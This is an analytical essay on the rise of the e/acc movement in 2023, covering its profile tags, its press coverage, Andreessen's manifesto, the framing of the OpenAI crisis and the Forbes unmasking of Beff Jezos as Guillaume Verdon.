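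Some forks reflected real disagreements. Erik Kannike, chief strategy officer of an Estonian defence start-up, was promoting "eu/acc", for European acceleration. He told Smith that the European Union's AI Act at least made clear how companies had to behave, and that its privacy rules were good in the end, although he wanted smarter regulation. Arturo de Pablo, who ran an AI start-up in Madrid and took his inspiration from e/acc itself, called the same act "complete nonsense".

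The tag's variants made it easy to mock. One Twitter user compared the trend to "Tumblr girls playing with new genders", a reference to the blogging site where teenagers used to invent identity labels. Another called the tag "pronouns for tech people".

The second joke works partly because "she/her" and "e/acc" are both short strings with a slash that appear in the same part of a profile. It probably also had a political edge, since an investor who would never have listed pronouns might have disliked the comparison. *Pronoun Lists in Profile Bios Display Increased Prevalence* (Tucker and Jones, 2023) found that American Twitter users who listed pronouns were unusually likely to mention left-wing politics and unusually unlikely to mention finance or cryptocurrency.

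The "e/acc" tag is only partly comparable to pronouns in a profile, because it shows which side of an argument someone is on rather than how to refer to them. Bashir thought people could hold opinions without turning each one into a label such as "effective pragmatist". But labels suited a movement whose members met mostly online, where strangers often know nothing about each other beyond their profiles.

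### Two follower counts for one account

The press published two follower counts for the Beff Jezos account around the time *Forbes* named its owner. Solana gave the figure as "50k" in his defence of Jezos, dated 2 December 2023. Santiago Cortés gave 67.1k soon afterwards, probably in the week of 4 December, since her newsletter also mentions the new layoffs Spotify announced that day.

Subtracting one figure from the other gives a gain of 17,100 followers, or 34 per cent, within days, but the two figures aren't comparable. Santiago Cortés's looks copied from the profile, since Twitter displays large totals in that form. Solana's is a round number that he might have remembered from weeks earlier or rounded down. If the account had 58,000 followers when he wrote, for example, the gain was about 9,000, or 16 per cent. Solana was also arguing that Jezos had too little influence to deserve exposure,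 so he had no reason to look for a higher number.

Verdon later also gave a figure of about 50,000, but he may have taken it from Solana's widely read article, so it is weak confirmation. The account could easily have gained thousands of followers from the publicity. Measuring that gain would require the account's follower counts from the days before and after 1 December, perhaps from archived copies of the profile.

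Even an exact follower count would only measure the audience of one account. Followers include opponents, reporters and people who enjoy arguments, and many of each must have followed the account in the week of the unmasking.

### Why it grew in 2023

ChatGPT's release fits the dates best as the start of the growth. In Know Your Meme's selection, the first tweets about e/acc with more than a thousand likes came in the four months after the release, as did the Spaces with Andreessen and Grimes. All this happened before the pause letter of 22 March, so the letter can't have set off the growth. In December 2023, Roose described e/acc as one of the groups "that have emerged from the AI boom of the past year", although it began six months before ChatGPT's release.

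But ChatGPT made people interested in everything to do with AI, including its dangers, so it explains e/acc's bigger audience better than it explains why somebody would choose e/acc over its rivals. The pause letter and the statement on extinction risk that followed on 30 May may explain that choice, because they gave people who liked building AI something specific to oppose. Peadar Coyle, an e/acc supporter and a co-founder of the London company AudioStack, told Smith that he saw the movement as "kind of a reaction" to AI doomerism. Nadia Asparouhova gives a similar explanation in The New Atlantis.

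This is plausible, and the tag became noticeable in the months after the letter and the statement. But their effects are hard to separate, because they came ten weeks apart and OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter. A software engineer who added the tag in June 2023 could have been responding to any of these events, or to a friend who already had it.

Jess and Bayhan (2024), in *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, came closest to a before-and-after test of the letter by comparing the emotional tone and vocabulary of tweets about ChatGPT from the two periods. They also described a narrower search that first finds users who tweeted about the letter, then collects what those users wrote about the wider subject. They didn't study e/acc or profile tags, but the method could be used to check whether people who argued about the letter then began to use the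 word "e/acc".

The other popular explanation is that famous adopters spread e/acc. The subculture was more than sixteen months old when Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023, so Smith can't be right that the manifesto inspired it. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* more accurately describes the manifesto as formalising a position that had already gained traction. Many Europeans may still have first heard of e/acc through the manifesto. Coyle said that part of the attraction was that Andreessen was "a very famous tech luminary".

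Attention from well-known people and e/acc's growth probably reinforced each other. Andreessen joined the founders' Space when e/acc was already becoming popular, and his tag then introduced the name to many people who had never heard of Beff Jezos. Most likely, ChatGPT first enlarged the audience, the letter and the statement then made people take sides, and investors finally spread the label to people who didn't follow arguments about AI. The dates support that order, but they don't show how many people joined at each stage.

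### What a proper count would take

No systematic count of e/acc profiles seems to have been published, but one could be made using the method in Tucker and Jones's study of pronouns. They used a random 1 per cent sample of all public tweets, which Twitter streamed to researchers with each author's biography at the time of the tweet. They kept accounts whose stated location was in the United States and randomly chose one observation per account per year, so that frequent tweeters weren't counted more than once. This gave them between 5.45 million and 10.64 million accounts a year from 2015 to 2022, though the data covered only part of 2015 and 2022.

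They then split each biography into separate words and calculated a word's prevalence:

prevalence = (biographies containing the word ÷ all biographies) × 10,000

In the first half of 2022, "she/her" had a prevalence of 224.4 and "student" had one of 84. The program behind these figures treated a slash as part of a word, which was necessary for counting pronouns and would also keep "e/acc" intact. A program that split words at the slash would count "acc" instead, and so include fans of the Atlantic Coast Conference in American college sport. Even with the slash kept, "not e/acc" would count as a use of the tag, and someone would have to decide whether to count "eu/acc" and "d/acc".

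The sample needs to be this large because the tag was rare. Tucker and Jones cite an estimate of 76.9 million American accounts in January 2022. If 1,000 of them had "e/acc" in their biographies, the prevalence would be 0.13 per 10,000 accounts, and a sample of 5.45 million would include about 71 of them, give or take 16 or so by chance. That is enough for a rough annual figure. A single day's sample of about 200,000 people would contain only two or three, too few to show a change from the day before. The sample would also overrepresent supporters who tweeted constantly and miss those who only read.

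Tucker and Jones's study can't show how the e/acc tag spread, because its data end on 30 June 2022, a month after the name appeared. They left out the following months because the data stream became unreliable in August, they moved to a new version of it in September, and Twitter changed owners in October. Those disruptions came just before e/acc began to grow. The study also covered biographies but not display names, so it would have missed Tan and Shkreli if they had the tag only in their names. It would also have missed users who gave a joke as their location.

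These gaps are hard to fill afterwards. *Quantifying collective identity online from self-defining hashtags* explains that an ordinary request to Twitter for an old tweet returned the author's current profile. Only the live stream included the profile from the time of the tweet, so researchers had to record the stream live. Twitter has since ended free access for academics, as Jess and Bayhan point out.

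A count over time could also help explain why the tag spread. If many people added it in the fortnight after 22 March 2023, that would suggest the pause letter was a cause, while a rise in January would point to ChatGPT. But the sample contains only people who posted. *LGBTQ Visibility Measured Consistently and Persistently in US Twitter Bios* (Jones and Cisternino, 2024) used the same kind of data and found that accounts with words such as "gay" and "trans" in their biographies were especially visible on days of political or violent events. A jump in "e/acc" on the weekend of Altman's dismissal might likewise only mean that people who already had the tag were posting more than usual. A rise that lasted for weeks would be better evidence of new adopters. Since the average user updates a biography only about once a year, some people may also have changed their minds in March but not updated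 their profiles until the autumn.

The influence of famous adopters would be even harder to establish. Tucker and Jones examined the accounts connected to about 3,000 users with pronouns in their biographies and 3,000 without. Users with pronouns followed one another more often than expected by chance. They may have copied their friends, sought out others who listed pronouns, or found each other because they were alike in other ways. The same uncertainty would apply to Andreessen's followers, many of whom liked technology and disliked regulation before he added the tag. A researcher would have to know who added it after he did, and compare them with similar people who didn't follow him.

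Some of the necessary data may already exist. *HINENI* (Handzlik, Jones and Skiena) describes a dataset drawn from 420 million Twitter profiles over twelve years and divided among 32 countries. *Building the Ipseome* (Jones, 2026) reports that this dataset and a companion one for the United States both run through 2023, and that anyone can search them online for free. If "e/acc" was common enough to be included, they could show whether it rose between 2022 and 2023, and whether it had reached Europe by the time Smith was writing about it there. Both give only one figure per year, though, so they could not show whether a rise in 2023 was due to ChatGPT, the pause letter, the extinction statement or Andreessen's profile.

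## How the press took up the story in 2023

The earliest known press report on e/acc appeared in *Business Insider* on 28 July 2023. The article, by Hasan Chowdhury, covered "Silicon Valley's favorite obscure theory about progress at all costs" and had Marc Andreessen's name in the headline. Chowdhury reported that Andreessen and Garry Tan had both put "e/acc" in their profiles. *The Irish Times* mentioned the tag about six weeks later.

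Chowdhury also suggested that e/acc's ideas probably came from Nick Land, a detail that later reporters would repeat.

The Irish Times followed on 7 September with a column about the extremes that attract rich people in technology. The columnist grouped e/acc with fasting for 20 hours a day and preparing for disaster with bunkers, called it the "latest obscure philosophy", and named the same two investors. The same adjective and examples suggest that the columnist had read *Business Insider*, although anyone could have looked at the investors' profiles.

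A month later, on 7 October, The Information, a subscription site for technology news, published a report by Margaux MacColl on the "Pro-AI Movement Taking Over Silicon Valley". E/acc is unlikely to have gone from obscurity to taking over an industry between September and October, so neither headline is a reliable guide to its size.

MacColl's headline began with a quotation, "It's a Cult". Soon afterwards, a writer for Gizmodo told readers that the group had "appropriately been referred to as a 'cult'". That description probably came from The Information, in which case one person's insult had given the group a reputation as a cult within weeks.

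### Andreessen's manifesto

On Monday 16 October, Andreessen gave reporters a much easier story by publishing *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which a billionaire listed his enemies (Andreessen, 2023). In about 5,000 words, he argued that everything good comes from growth and that only technology can keep growth going. He wanted to multiply energy use a thousandfold and thought the human population could pass 50 billion. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he described deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder".

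Andreessen declared a belief in "accelerationism", without the word "effective". Much of the text would still have been familiar to readers of the tenets post. He too called the market a form of intelligence, thought central planners could never know enough, and wrote of "embracing variance". But he rejected the post-human half. Technology "serves us", he wrote, and people will always be its masters. He wanted billions more people, while Jezos and bayeslord had no particular allegiance to biological bodies.

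Reporters who treated the manifesto as a statement of e/acc were therefore partly right. Its clearest link to e/acc is the closing list of "patron saints", in which Andreessen included both Beff Jezos and bayeslord.

Two reports from the next day show that journalists could still cover Andreessen without using the label. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quoted his definition of accelerationism but never mentioned e/acc. It focused more on his influence, noting that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and that he was due at Schumer's forum on AI the following week. It also noted that early investors in AI would be among the people who gained most. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, did call it an "effective-accelerationist manifesto", without explaining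 the phrase. Meyer liked the promised abundance but objected that Andreessen attacked everything between his own position and the opposite extreme, including ordinary risk management.

Scholars also responded on the academic group blog Crooked Timber. Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, thought that Silicon Valley had lost most of its old utopianism and appearance of responsibility over the previous year, citing layoffs and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the text and concluded that it was less a political manifesto than a creed.

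Each writer chose a different ancestor from Andreessen's list of patron saints, which has more than 50 names. Farrell chose the economist Friedrich Hayek. Vice chose Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, and Mother Jones chose Land. But the list reflects Andreessen's own tastes, and he published it more than sixteen months after e/acc got its name. Marinetti can help explain Andreessen, who reworked a passage from the Futurist manifesto of 1909 with "technology" in place of "poetry", but not the four friends who started e/acc on Twitter.

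The Ankler, an entertainment-business newsletter, credited the manifesto with having "mainstreamed an esoteric idea", but reported that Hollywood barely noticed it while people on X discussed it for weeks. Ezra Klein had taken three months away from his *New York Times* column to work on a book, and Mother Jones reported that his first column back argued against the manifesto.

Newspapers abroad also covered e/acc. On 30 October *The Sydney Morning Herald* called it Silicon Valley's latest fad. On 10 November, in the Munich daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Simon Hurtz presented the manifesto as an expression of e/acc, under a headline meaning "Their god is AI". E/acc was thus an international story a week before the crisis at OpenAI. Citation Needed dates the phrase's entry into the mainstream slightly later.

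By then writers had compared e/acc or its ideas to a cult, a creed and the worship of a god, and in December Kevin Roose would write of "quasi-religious schisms". Writers probably copied the word "cult" from one another, but a reporter could easily have thought of religion independently, since the founders had been writing about the "will of the universe" since 2022 and Andreessen had named saints.

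### The crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November, and by the following Tuesday he had his job back. The directors accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Without a fuller explanation, many reporters attributed the dismissal to the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists.

Lichtenberg wrote in *Fortune* on the Sunday that the public still didn't know exactly why the board had acted. He nevertheless divided Silicon Valley into "accelerationists" and "doomers", and traced the tension to OpenAI's structure, in which a non-profit board controlled a subsidiary that could make limited profits.

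Much of his evidence came from tweets by one side. Andreessen had reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the head of a manufacturing company, who told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one shot on a "ridiculous stunt". Jezos replied that this had always been the doomers' plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised his followers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly". There is no sign that any of these men knew what had happened in the boardroom. But their interpretation suited a reporter who had to explain the weekend quickly, and it made a small movement look like one of the two main powers in the industry.

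Wikipedia turned its redirect for "effective accelerationism" into a full article on 20 November, while Altman was still out of office. Its editors gave the same date for consulting the *Business Insider* and *Information* articles. The crisis is the most likely reason for the timing, though the manifesto had been attracting attention for a month. From then on, reporters who searched for e/acc could find a summary based partly on earlier press reports.

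The two-sided story had some basis. Two of the directors who removed Altman supported effective altruism, according to Julia Steinberg's article of 19 December in The Free Press. Mother Jones reported that people in both camps also speculated at the time that Altman had lost his job for caring too little about safety, though its writer treated the connection as a rumour.

Altman fits the story badly, because he had signed the statement on extinction risk in May, while e/acc supporters thought that risk was close to zero. The Free Press conceded that he "does not call himself e/acc" before describing him as the movement's poster boy. Émile Torres pointed out in Truthdig that Altman had argued for government regulation of projects like his own, and so had "one foot in the AI safety camp".

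The best evidence that Altman was an accelerationist is a single tweet, "you cannot out-accelerate me". Roose described it as a joking reply to Jezos. The Free Press dated the tweet to 2022 and used it to show how Altman felt about doomsday scenarios, without mentioning Jezos or calling it a joke. If that date is right, the tweet is more interesting as evidence that the head of OpenAI had noticed the Jezos account within seven months of e/acc's founding than as evidence of his opinions.

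Steinberg also reported, citing one unnamed source, that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who threatened to resign were "of the e/acc mindset". Employees had other reasons to want Altman back, such as loyalty to him and the value of their shares, so asking for his return doesn't show that they supported e/acc.

Musk also doesn't fit the story well. Lichtenberg put him at the head of the doomers, but swarthy had illustrated the first point of the founding newsletter with one of Musk's tweets, and Musk's ally David Sacks was among those calling for Altman's return.

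In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that Sam Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. The review may not be conclusive, since OpenAI commissioned it and released only the summary. But it is better evidence than tweets from people who weren't there, and it counts against the idea that the board was fighting accelerationism.

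### More than two sides

By the end of the month, some writers had objected to framing the argument about AI as a contest between effective altruists and effective accelerationists. Molly White called this framing a trap in Citation Needed. She wrote that both groups assumed a superhuman machine would arrive soon, which left little room to discuss how AI was already harming people through biased algorithms, badly paid hidden labour and the erosion of artists' rights. She also thought it was no coincidence that this assumption was convenient for companies selling AI.

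The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow took up her argument on 27 November in *The real AI fight*, published on Pluralistic. He compared the two camps to Tweedledum and Tweedledee, and placed people who worry about present harms, such as an insurer's system for denying claims, "about a million miles away" from both. He did not oppose AI itself, and praised a small non-profit that used a language model to find police officers' names in the files of wrongful convictions.

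White and Doctorow were right that the press had left people out. An Axios reporter had already written on 17 October that debates about AI safety "often cleave into two sides", and had mentioned a separate group of critics, many of them academics, who dismissed both as hype. The two-sided frame and the main objection to it therefore predated the OpenAI crisis, which added specific people to represent each side.

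Doctorow overstated what effective accelerationists believed, though. He wrote that they also think language models could grow into something able to annihilate or enslave humanity, and want to speed up anyway. Verdon, for one, thought the risk was negligible. Doctorow also compared the hope of getting superintelligence from language models to breeding faster horses until one becomes a locomotive. That comparison looks much weaker after the progress those models have since made.

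People who share a premise can still have an important disagreement. Two doctors may agree that a patient is seriously ill but disagree about whether to operate, and the patient has good reason to care who is right. Even Torres, who called the quarrel a family dispute, wrote that the differences were "not trivial".

These criticisms were not fully independent. Doctorow openly built on White, who recommended the work of AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru. Torres had developed a theory of Silicon Valley ideologies with Gebru.

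### A warning from the Commerce Secretary

On Saturday 2 December Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. President Biden's executive order on AI had just given her department new responsibilities. The news that day was about China, and *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) led with her request for more money to enforce export controls.

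Raimondo also mentioned e/acc, though not by its exact name. The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* has the fullest quotation. She described "a view in Silicon Valley" that she summed up as "move fast and break things" and "effective acceleration", then said, "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous."

"Move fast and break things" was Facebook's old motto and is much older than e/acc. Raimondo combined it with the movement's name, which she got slightly wrong, so she or her staff had probably heard of e/acc without studying it. Even this limited recognition was notable, because the movement had begun only eighteen months earlier as a reply to a joke.

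Later writers made Raimondo's remark sound weightier. The Free Press dropped the motto from the quotation, leaving "effective acceleration" as her only target, and told readers that she had "damned" e/acc. Dylan Dean, the software engineer who wrote the hostile article in The National Interest, described her as railing against it. Dean objected that if AI really was so dangerous, America had all the more reason to stay ahead of China. Roose wrote that "officials in Washington were warning about its growing influence". He may have known of others, but if he meant Raimondo, she was only one official and had warned about recklessness, not influence.

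### Two articles in December

Roose's column appeared in *The New York Times* on 10 December, nine days after *Forbes* named Verdon. Roose described the nightclub party and explained e/acc's intellectual roots to general readers, connecting it with Land, the transhumanists and the Extropians, an earlier Californian group who also valued progress and resisted limits on technology. He also reported that the movement had spread beyond AI, with some of its leaders promoting cryptocurrencies or nuclear fusion.

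He also quoted Peter S. Park, an AI researcher at MIT who ran a safety advocacy group, calling e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". That is a fair description of parts of the tenets post, but it hardly describes Andreessen or most of the people who had put e/acc in their profiles.

The Free Press was friendlier and mainly contributed interviews with supporters. Augustus Doricko, who was 23, ran a cloud-seeding company with six employees and hoped to end drought in the American West. He described e/acc as his generation's revolt against a "death cult" of apocalyptic thinking, including about climate change. Antonio García Martínez, a technology founder and author, saw it as a return to the Silicon Valley he had joined in 2008. He accused the biggest companies of using AI safety as an excuse to keep start-ups out.

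In 2023, Chris Prucha of Notion counted himself and Tan among the "e/accs". Prucha described GrowSF, a group campaigning in San Francisco for more housing, better maths teaching and well-funded police, as e/acc's "first physical manifestation". These aims have very little to do with AI and nothing to do with entropy. For many supporters, e/acc had evidently come to mean being in favour of building things.

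Steinberg wrote that the founders' Twitter Spaces drew up to 10,000 listeners several times a week. She gave no source for the figure, which may include people who listened only briefly. Even so, the audience must have grown a lot from the five or ten listeners of earlier sessions.

### How later accounts tell the beginning

Reporters agreed broadly about what e/acc wanted, but much less about how it started.

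| Account | Date | How e/acc began |
|---|---|---|
| *Business Insider* | 28 July 2023 | Four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter in May 2022. |
| Roose | 10 December 2023 | A group formed on social media in 2022, as a cheeky response to effective altruism. |
| Truthdig | 14 December 2023 | It was Verdon's "brainchild". |
| The Free Press | 19 December 2023 | Beff Jezos and bayeslord hosted a late-night Twitter Space in May 2022. |
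| Mother Jones | January–February 2024 issue | "A few anonymous Twitter accounts" started it in 2022. |
| 404 Media | By December 2025 | Executives and Twitter users already held the position that Andreessen formalised in October 2023. |

The most detailed versions are not the most reliable. The Free Press gave a month, a time of day and two names, but left out zestular and creatine_cycle. Its account probably reflects what the two remaining spokesmen remembered. The tweets of May 2022 contradict nothing in the vaguer sentence in Mother Jones.

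404 Media begins the story with Andreessen's manifesto, which is sensible because its article is about technology investors who backed Donald Trump and, in the writer's view, got a "decel" president. The article mentions Jezos as an example of the "Twitter shitposters" who came before Andreessen, but it doesn't say that e/acc was more than a year old when the manifesto appeared. Nadia Asparouhova, writing in The New Atlantis in early 2024, had gone back to the first tweets, so later accounts varied with what the writer wanted to explain and did not simply get worse with time.

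The detail that outlets repeated most was Land's influence. Lichtenberg credited *Business Insider* for it, though few others credited what they borrowed. *Mother Jones* claimed that the founders had avoided admitting the debt because of Land's reputation. In fact, the founders had named him in both the first newsletter and the notes to the tenets post, which suggests that *Mother Jones* relied on other people's descriptions of the founding texts or read them in a hurry.

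The press also kept using the two-sided story after the crisis that had made it popular. In January 2024, Ethan Zuckerman organised his Prospect article around the two camps, though he also explained how much they had in common. A month later, Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* opened by describing champions of progress fighting the forces of doom in San Francisco's nightclubs and hacker houses, then told readers that this was e/acc's "recruitment pitch".

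## The unmasking of Beff Jezos in December 2023

On the evening of 1 December 2023, *Forbes* identified the man behind the Beff Jezos account as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and was quietly running an AI hardware start-up called Extropic. Emily Baker-White wrote the article, with a contribution from Alex Konrad, and Verdon gave her an interview. Santiago Cortés reported that Verdon told *Forbes* he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of his online persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

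Four weeks later, Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had kept his scientific career, his company and the account separate until *Forbes* connected them. He had kept the company secret partly out of habit from his time at Google X.

### Verdon and Extropic

Verdon grew up wanting to find a theory of everything, and studied black holes and the early universe. Then, as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had a "crisis of faith". He stopped hoping to be the hero who describes the whole universe in a few equations, and decided his time was better spent on machines that help people perceive and predict the world.

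He studied mathematics and physics at McGill University in Montreal and then quantum information at the University of Waterloo, according to BetaKit's *Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic secures over $14 million*. During his doctorate he started the project that became TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software for running AI models on quantum computers. He later led quantum technology in Google X's physics and AI team. After leaving, he gave up his apartment, sold his car and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics chips, which he used at his parents' house.

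He founded Extropic, originally called Qyber, in 2022, the same year as e/acc. Deana, who writes for the newsletter *Malware by Boys Club*, reported that he had funded the company with profits from NFTs, a kind of digital collectible.

Ordinary chips use energy to suppress noise, the random jitter of electrons, so that a 0 doesn't accidentally become a 1. Generative AI models often need random numbers, which a conventional computer has to calculate. Extropic's idea is to get some of this randomness from the noise instead. Extropic (2023) described a computer that would use the "natural entropy of the world" as an asset, but gave few technical details. The thermodynamics in the tenets post was therefore also the basis of its author's business.

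This gave Verdon a financial interest in the position he argued as Jezos, because a company that sells AI hardware does better if AI grows quickly and governments don't restrict it. Some of his investors also had ties to the movement. Garry Tan had the e/acc tag in his profile, Amjad Masad had joined the founders' Spaces, Chris Prucha counted himself among the "e/accs", and Balaji Srinivasan's network states feature in the tenets post. It is unclear how many of them knew Verdon was Jezos when they invested.

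### Documents and a voice

*Forbes* contacted Verdon's investors before publishing. The investors messaged him that the reporters had "figured out everything" and asked what he was going to do, which he found "pretty scary" because investors are the closest thing a founder has to a boss. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a first reporter was missing some of the pieces on "the Thursday", and that *Forbes* then combined notes from across the organisation. If he meant the day before publication, he had little more than a day to decide how to respond.

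He also said that the reporters had gone through his Facebook account and filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies that raise money privately usually have to file a form that lists their executives. Such a form could have connected Verdon with Extropic, but not with Jezos.

Voice analysis linked Jezos to Verdon, or at least strengthened the link. Fridman understood that *Forbes* had compared talks Verdon gave under his own name with Jezos's voice in Twitter Spaces, and Verdon agreed. According to later summaries of the article, the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver carried out the comparison. Fridman thought the match had come mainly from the voice, but the reporters must already have suspected Verdon, because the laboratory needed a known speaker to compare with Jezos.

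In a comparison of this kind, an examiner measures features that depend on a speaker's throat, mouth and habits, such as pitch and the resonances of the vowels. Similarity alone proves little because many people sound alike. The examiner therefore estimates how probable the observed similarity would be if one person had made both recordings, then how probable it would be if two different people of the same sex and a similar accent had made them. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which updates whatever odds the other evidence already supports:

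odds after the comparison = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the ratio were 1,000. If Jezos were equally likely to be any of 100,000 male engineers, that result would raise the probability for the man tested to only about 1 per cent. If filings and other clues had already put the probability that he was Verdon at 50 per cent, the same result would raise it to 99.9 per cent. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the laboratory. A voice comparison is therefore much more useful for checking a suspect already identified by other evidence than for finding one.

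The ratio's reliability also depends on the recordings. Twitter compresses the audio in a Space, and people speak differently when joking late at night than when lecturing, so the examiner has to test the method on similarly mismatched recordings. Even a perfect match would show only who was speaking, not whether the same person wrote every tweet. Verdon settled the matter by admitting that he was Jezos, so the identification no longer has to rely on voice analysis.

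### Power and the public interest

Verdon and Mike Solana both report that *Forbes* justified naming Verdon by saying it was in the "public interest". Solana, who had obtained some of Baker-White's emails, wrote that Baker-White reached this decision with her editors. He asked her and Konrad for comment but had not heard back when he published his reply on 2 December.

Journalists who name pseudonymous people usually argue that the public should know who holds power. CoinDesk (2022) made this case during a dispute over the founders of the Bored Ape Yacht Club. The writer argued that even Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, was a fair subject for investigation, because he could crash the market by selling coins worth tens of billions of dollars.

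Verdon had nothing like that power. Solana called him a man with little influence, an early-stage start-up and 50,000 followers. Solana thought the real targets were Tan and Marc Andreessen, and that *Forbes* wanted to warn other anonymous posters against associating with them. He offered no direct evidence of that motive, and he reported only the decision about the public interest from the emails.

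The claim that Verdon had little influence also conflicts with his own account. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "a lot of executives" at AI companies cared what his community thought about any move they made. Andreessen had listed him as a patron saint six weeks before the article. Verdon, however, saw his influence as a reason for anonymity, arguing that people who criticise powerful companies need it because otherwise the companies know "where to apply pressure".

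Both conclusions are reasonable. Someone who can affect what AI companies do is a legitimate subject for reporters, and someone who criticises those companies may well need protection from them. But follower numbers alone are a poor reason to publish a name. Verdon was right to object to that reason, because if reporters may identify anyone who becomes popular enough, pseudonyms protect only people with small audiences.

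His company is a better reason for naming him. Readers of an anonymous account that opposed AI regulation couldn't have known that its owner was raising money for an AI hardware business. *Forbes* could have reported this conflict of interest without naming him, but then readers couldn't have checked the claim or looked up his investors. On balance, the public had a real interest in knowing about the business and a weaker one in knowing his name, but a reporter probably couldn't have fully informed them about the business without naming him.

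Solana also made a general case for anonymous speech. He pointed out that Americans had argued about politics under invented names at the country's founding, and that people had suffered in recent years for dissenting openly on public health, crime and gender. He had some sympathy for a recent proposal by Nikki Haley, a Republican presidential candidate, to ban anonymity on social media, because he thought real names would solve the problem of bots and foreign agents. But he thought powerful people like her could only gain from a ban, while everyone else would also lose something.

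This is a strong argument against abolishing anonymity but a weaker one against naming a particular person, since the writers of the founding period also had opponents who tried to identify them.

### The interview and the word "duress"

Solana wrote that Verdon had given the interview under "extreme emotional duress" and accused Baker-White of "implicit reputational extortion". Verdon told Fridman that he had admitted to being Jezos because *Forbes* "had me cornered".

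Reporters are expected to ask for a response before naming someone, and they often check facts with people who know the subject. Verdon could refuse an interview but probably couldn't stop the article. This put real pressure on him, especially because the request reached him through investors in his company. But in none of the published accounts did *Forbes* offer to keep his name secret in return for an interview, which would have been much closer to extortion.

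Solana's own advice also suggests that Verdon had a choice. Solana thought Verdon should have refused to talk, which would have left *Forbes* with little to print beyond an "unverified 'real name'". "Unverified" is too strong given the voice comparison, but the interview did make the identification certain. It also let others present Verdon as a willing participant. According to Solana, Baker-White shared a post in which the journalist William Tuton did so.

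Solana was angriest about the suggestion that Jezos was close to white supremacy. He traced it to a passage in the article connecting e/acc with Nick Land and Land's embrace of racism. He said no post by Jezos supported the suggestion. The article was fair to mention Land, since the founders had cited him, but citing a philosopher's theory of capitalism isn't evidence that they shared his views on race.

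### What counts as doxing

The two sides also disagreed about whether *Forbes* had "doxed" Verdon. In the narrow sense, doxing means publishing details, such as a home address, that help strangers threaten or attack someone. Fridman understood the word this way and asked Verdon to explain the broader sense, which covers publishing any private information the person doesn't want revealed.

The disagreement over the word "doxxing" predated the unmasking. In February 2022 Margaux MacColl, who later wrote the "It's a Cult" report, published "The Boys Who Cried 'Dox!'" in The Information's *Decryptor* series. When Danny Casale told her that he was "completely, fully doxxed", she thought of death threats and armed police sent to innocent people's homes, but technology circles evidently used the word much more loosely.

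Solana believed that dictionary definitions of "doxxing" supported him, but he thought that arguing about the word let journalists avoid the moral question of whether people have a right to speak anonymously. He was right that the definition doesn't settle whether *Forbes* behaved well. But the word still matters, because calling something doxxing implies some of the blame that people attach to harassment. No published account accuses *Forbes* of printing Verdon's address.

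BetaKit wrote that *Forbes* had "outed" Beff Jezos, while Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, referred to the unmasking as "identifying (or 'doxing')".

Verdon had thought that doxing was illegal, and asked Fridman where the line was. American law generally lets the press publish a person's real name, so "public interest" was mainly *Forbes*'s own editorial standard.

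### Opponents who took his side

Some of e/acc's critics condemned *Forbes* almost as strongly as Solana did. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, had his own reason to care, having deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2020 because *The New York Times* was planning to publish his surname.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305*, Alexander wrote that he disagreed with Jezos but that "doxxing isn't acceptable". He blocked Baker-White on X, and promised not to link to *Forbes* for at least a year and never to give its journalists an interview. He recalled that people had excused the exposure of his own name because he had revealed it elsewhere, and hoped that even they would think using voice recognition crossed a line. The distinction is fair, because someone who speaks under a pseudonym may not expect a laboratory to analyse the recording. However, Verdon had talked for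 hours in rooms that anyone could enter, so a former colleague could also have recognised him.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, told *Forbes* not to dox people even if they advocate policies "likely to kill you". He saw nothing wrong with building a reputation under a pseudonym. He also wrote that he hadn't seen anyone defend *Forbes*'s decision, although Konrad had done so on X, according to Solana. His impression is good evidence of opinion among rationalists and technologists on Twitter, but not outside those circles.

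### The proposed Community Notes

Some Twitter users tried to attach a correction to *Forbes*'s tweet through Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, which lets volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. As Fortune (2025) explained, a note appears under the post only if enough users with diverse perspectives rate it helpful.

By the morning after the article came out, someone had proposed a note accusing *Forbes* of doxing. The note defined doxing as publishing identifying information about a person without consent, called it unethical and "in some cases criminal", and linked to three web pages defining the word.

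Raters disagreed about the note. One user rated it helpful, according to Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), and another rated it not helpful less than an hour later, according to a second Birdwatch Archive page. A third user's rating, also on Birdwatch Archive, was "somewhat helpful". That user praised the note's clarity and sources but also marked it as unneeded.

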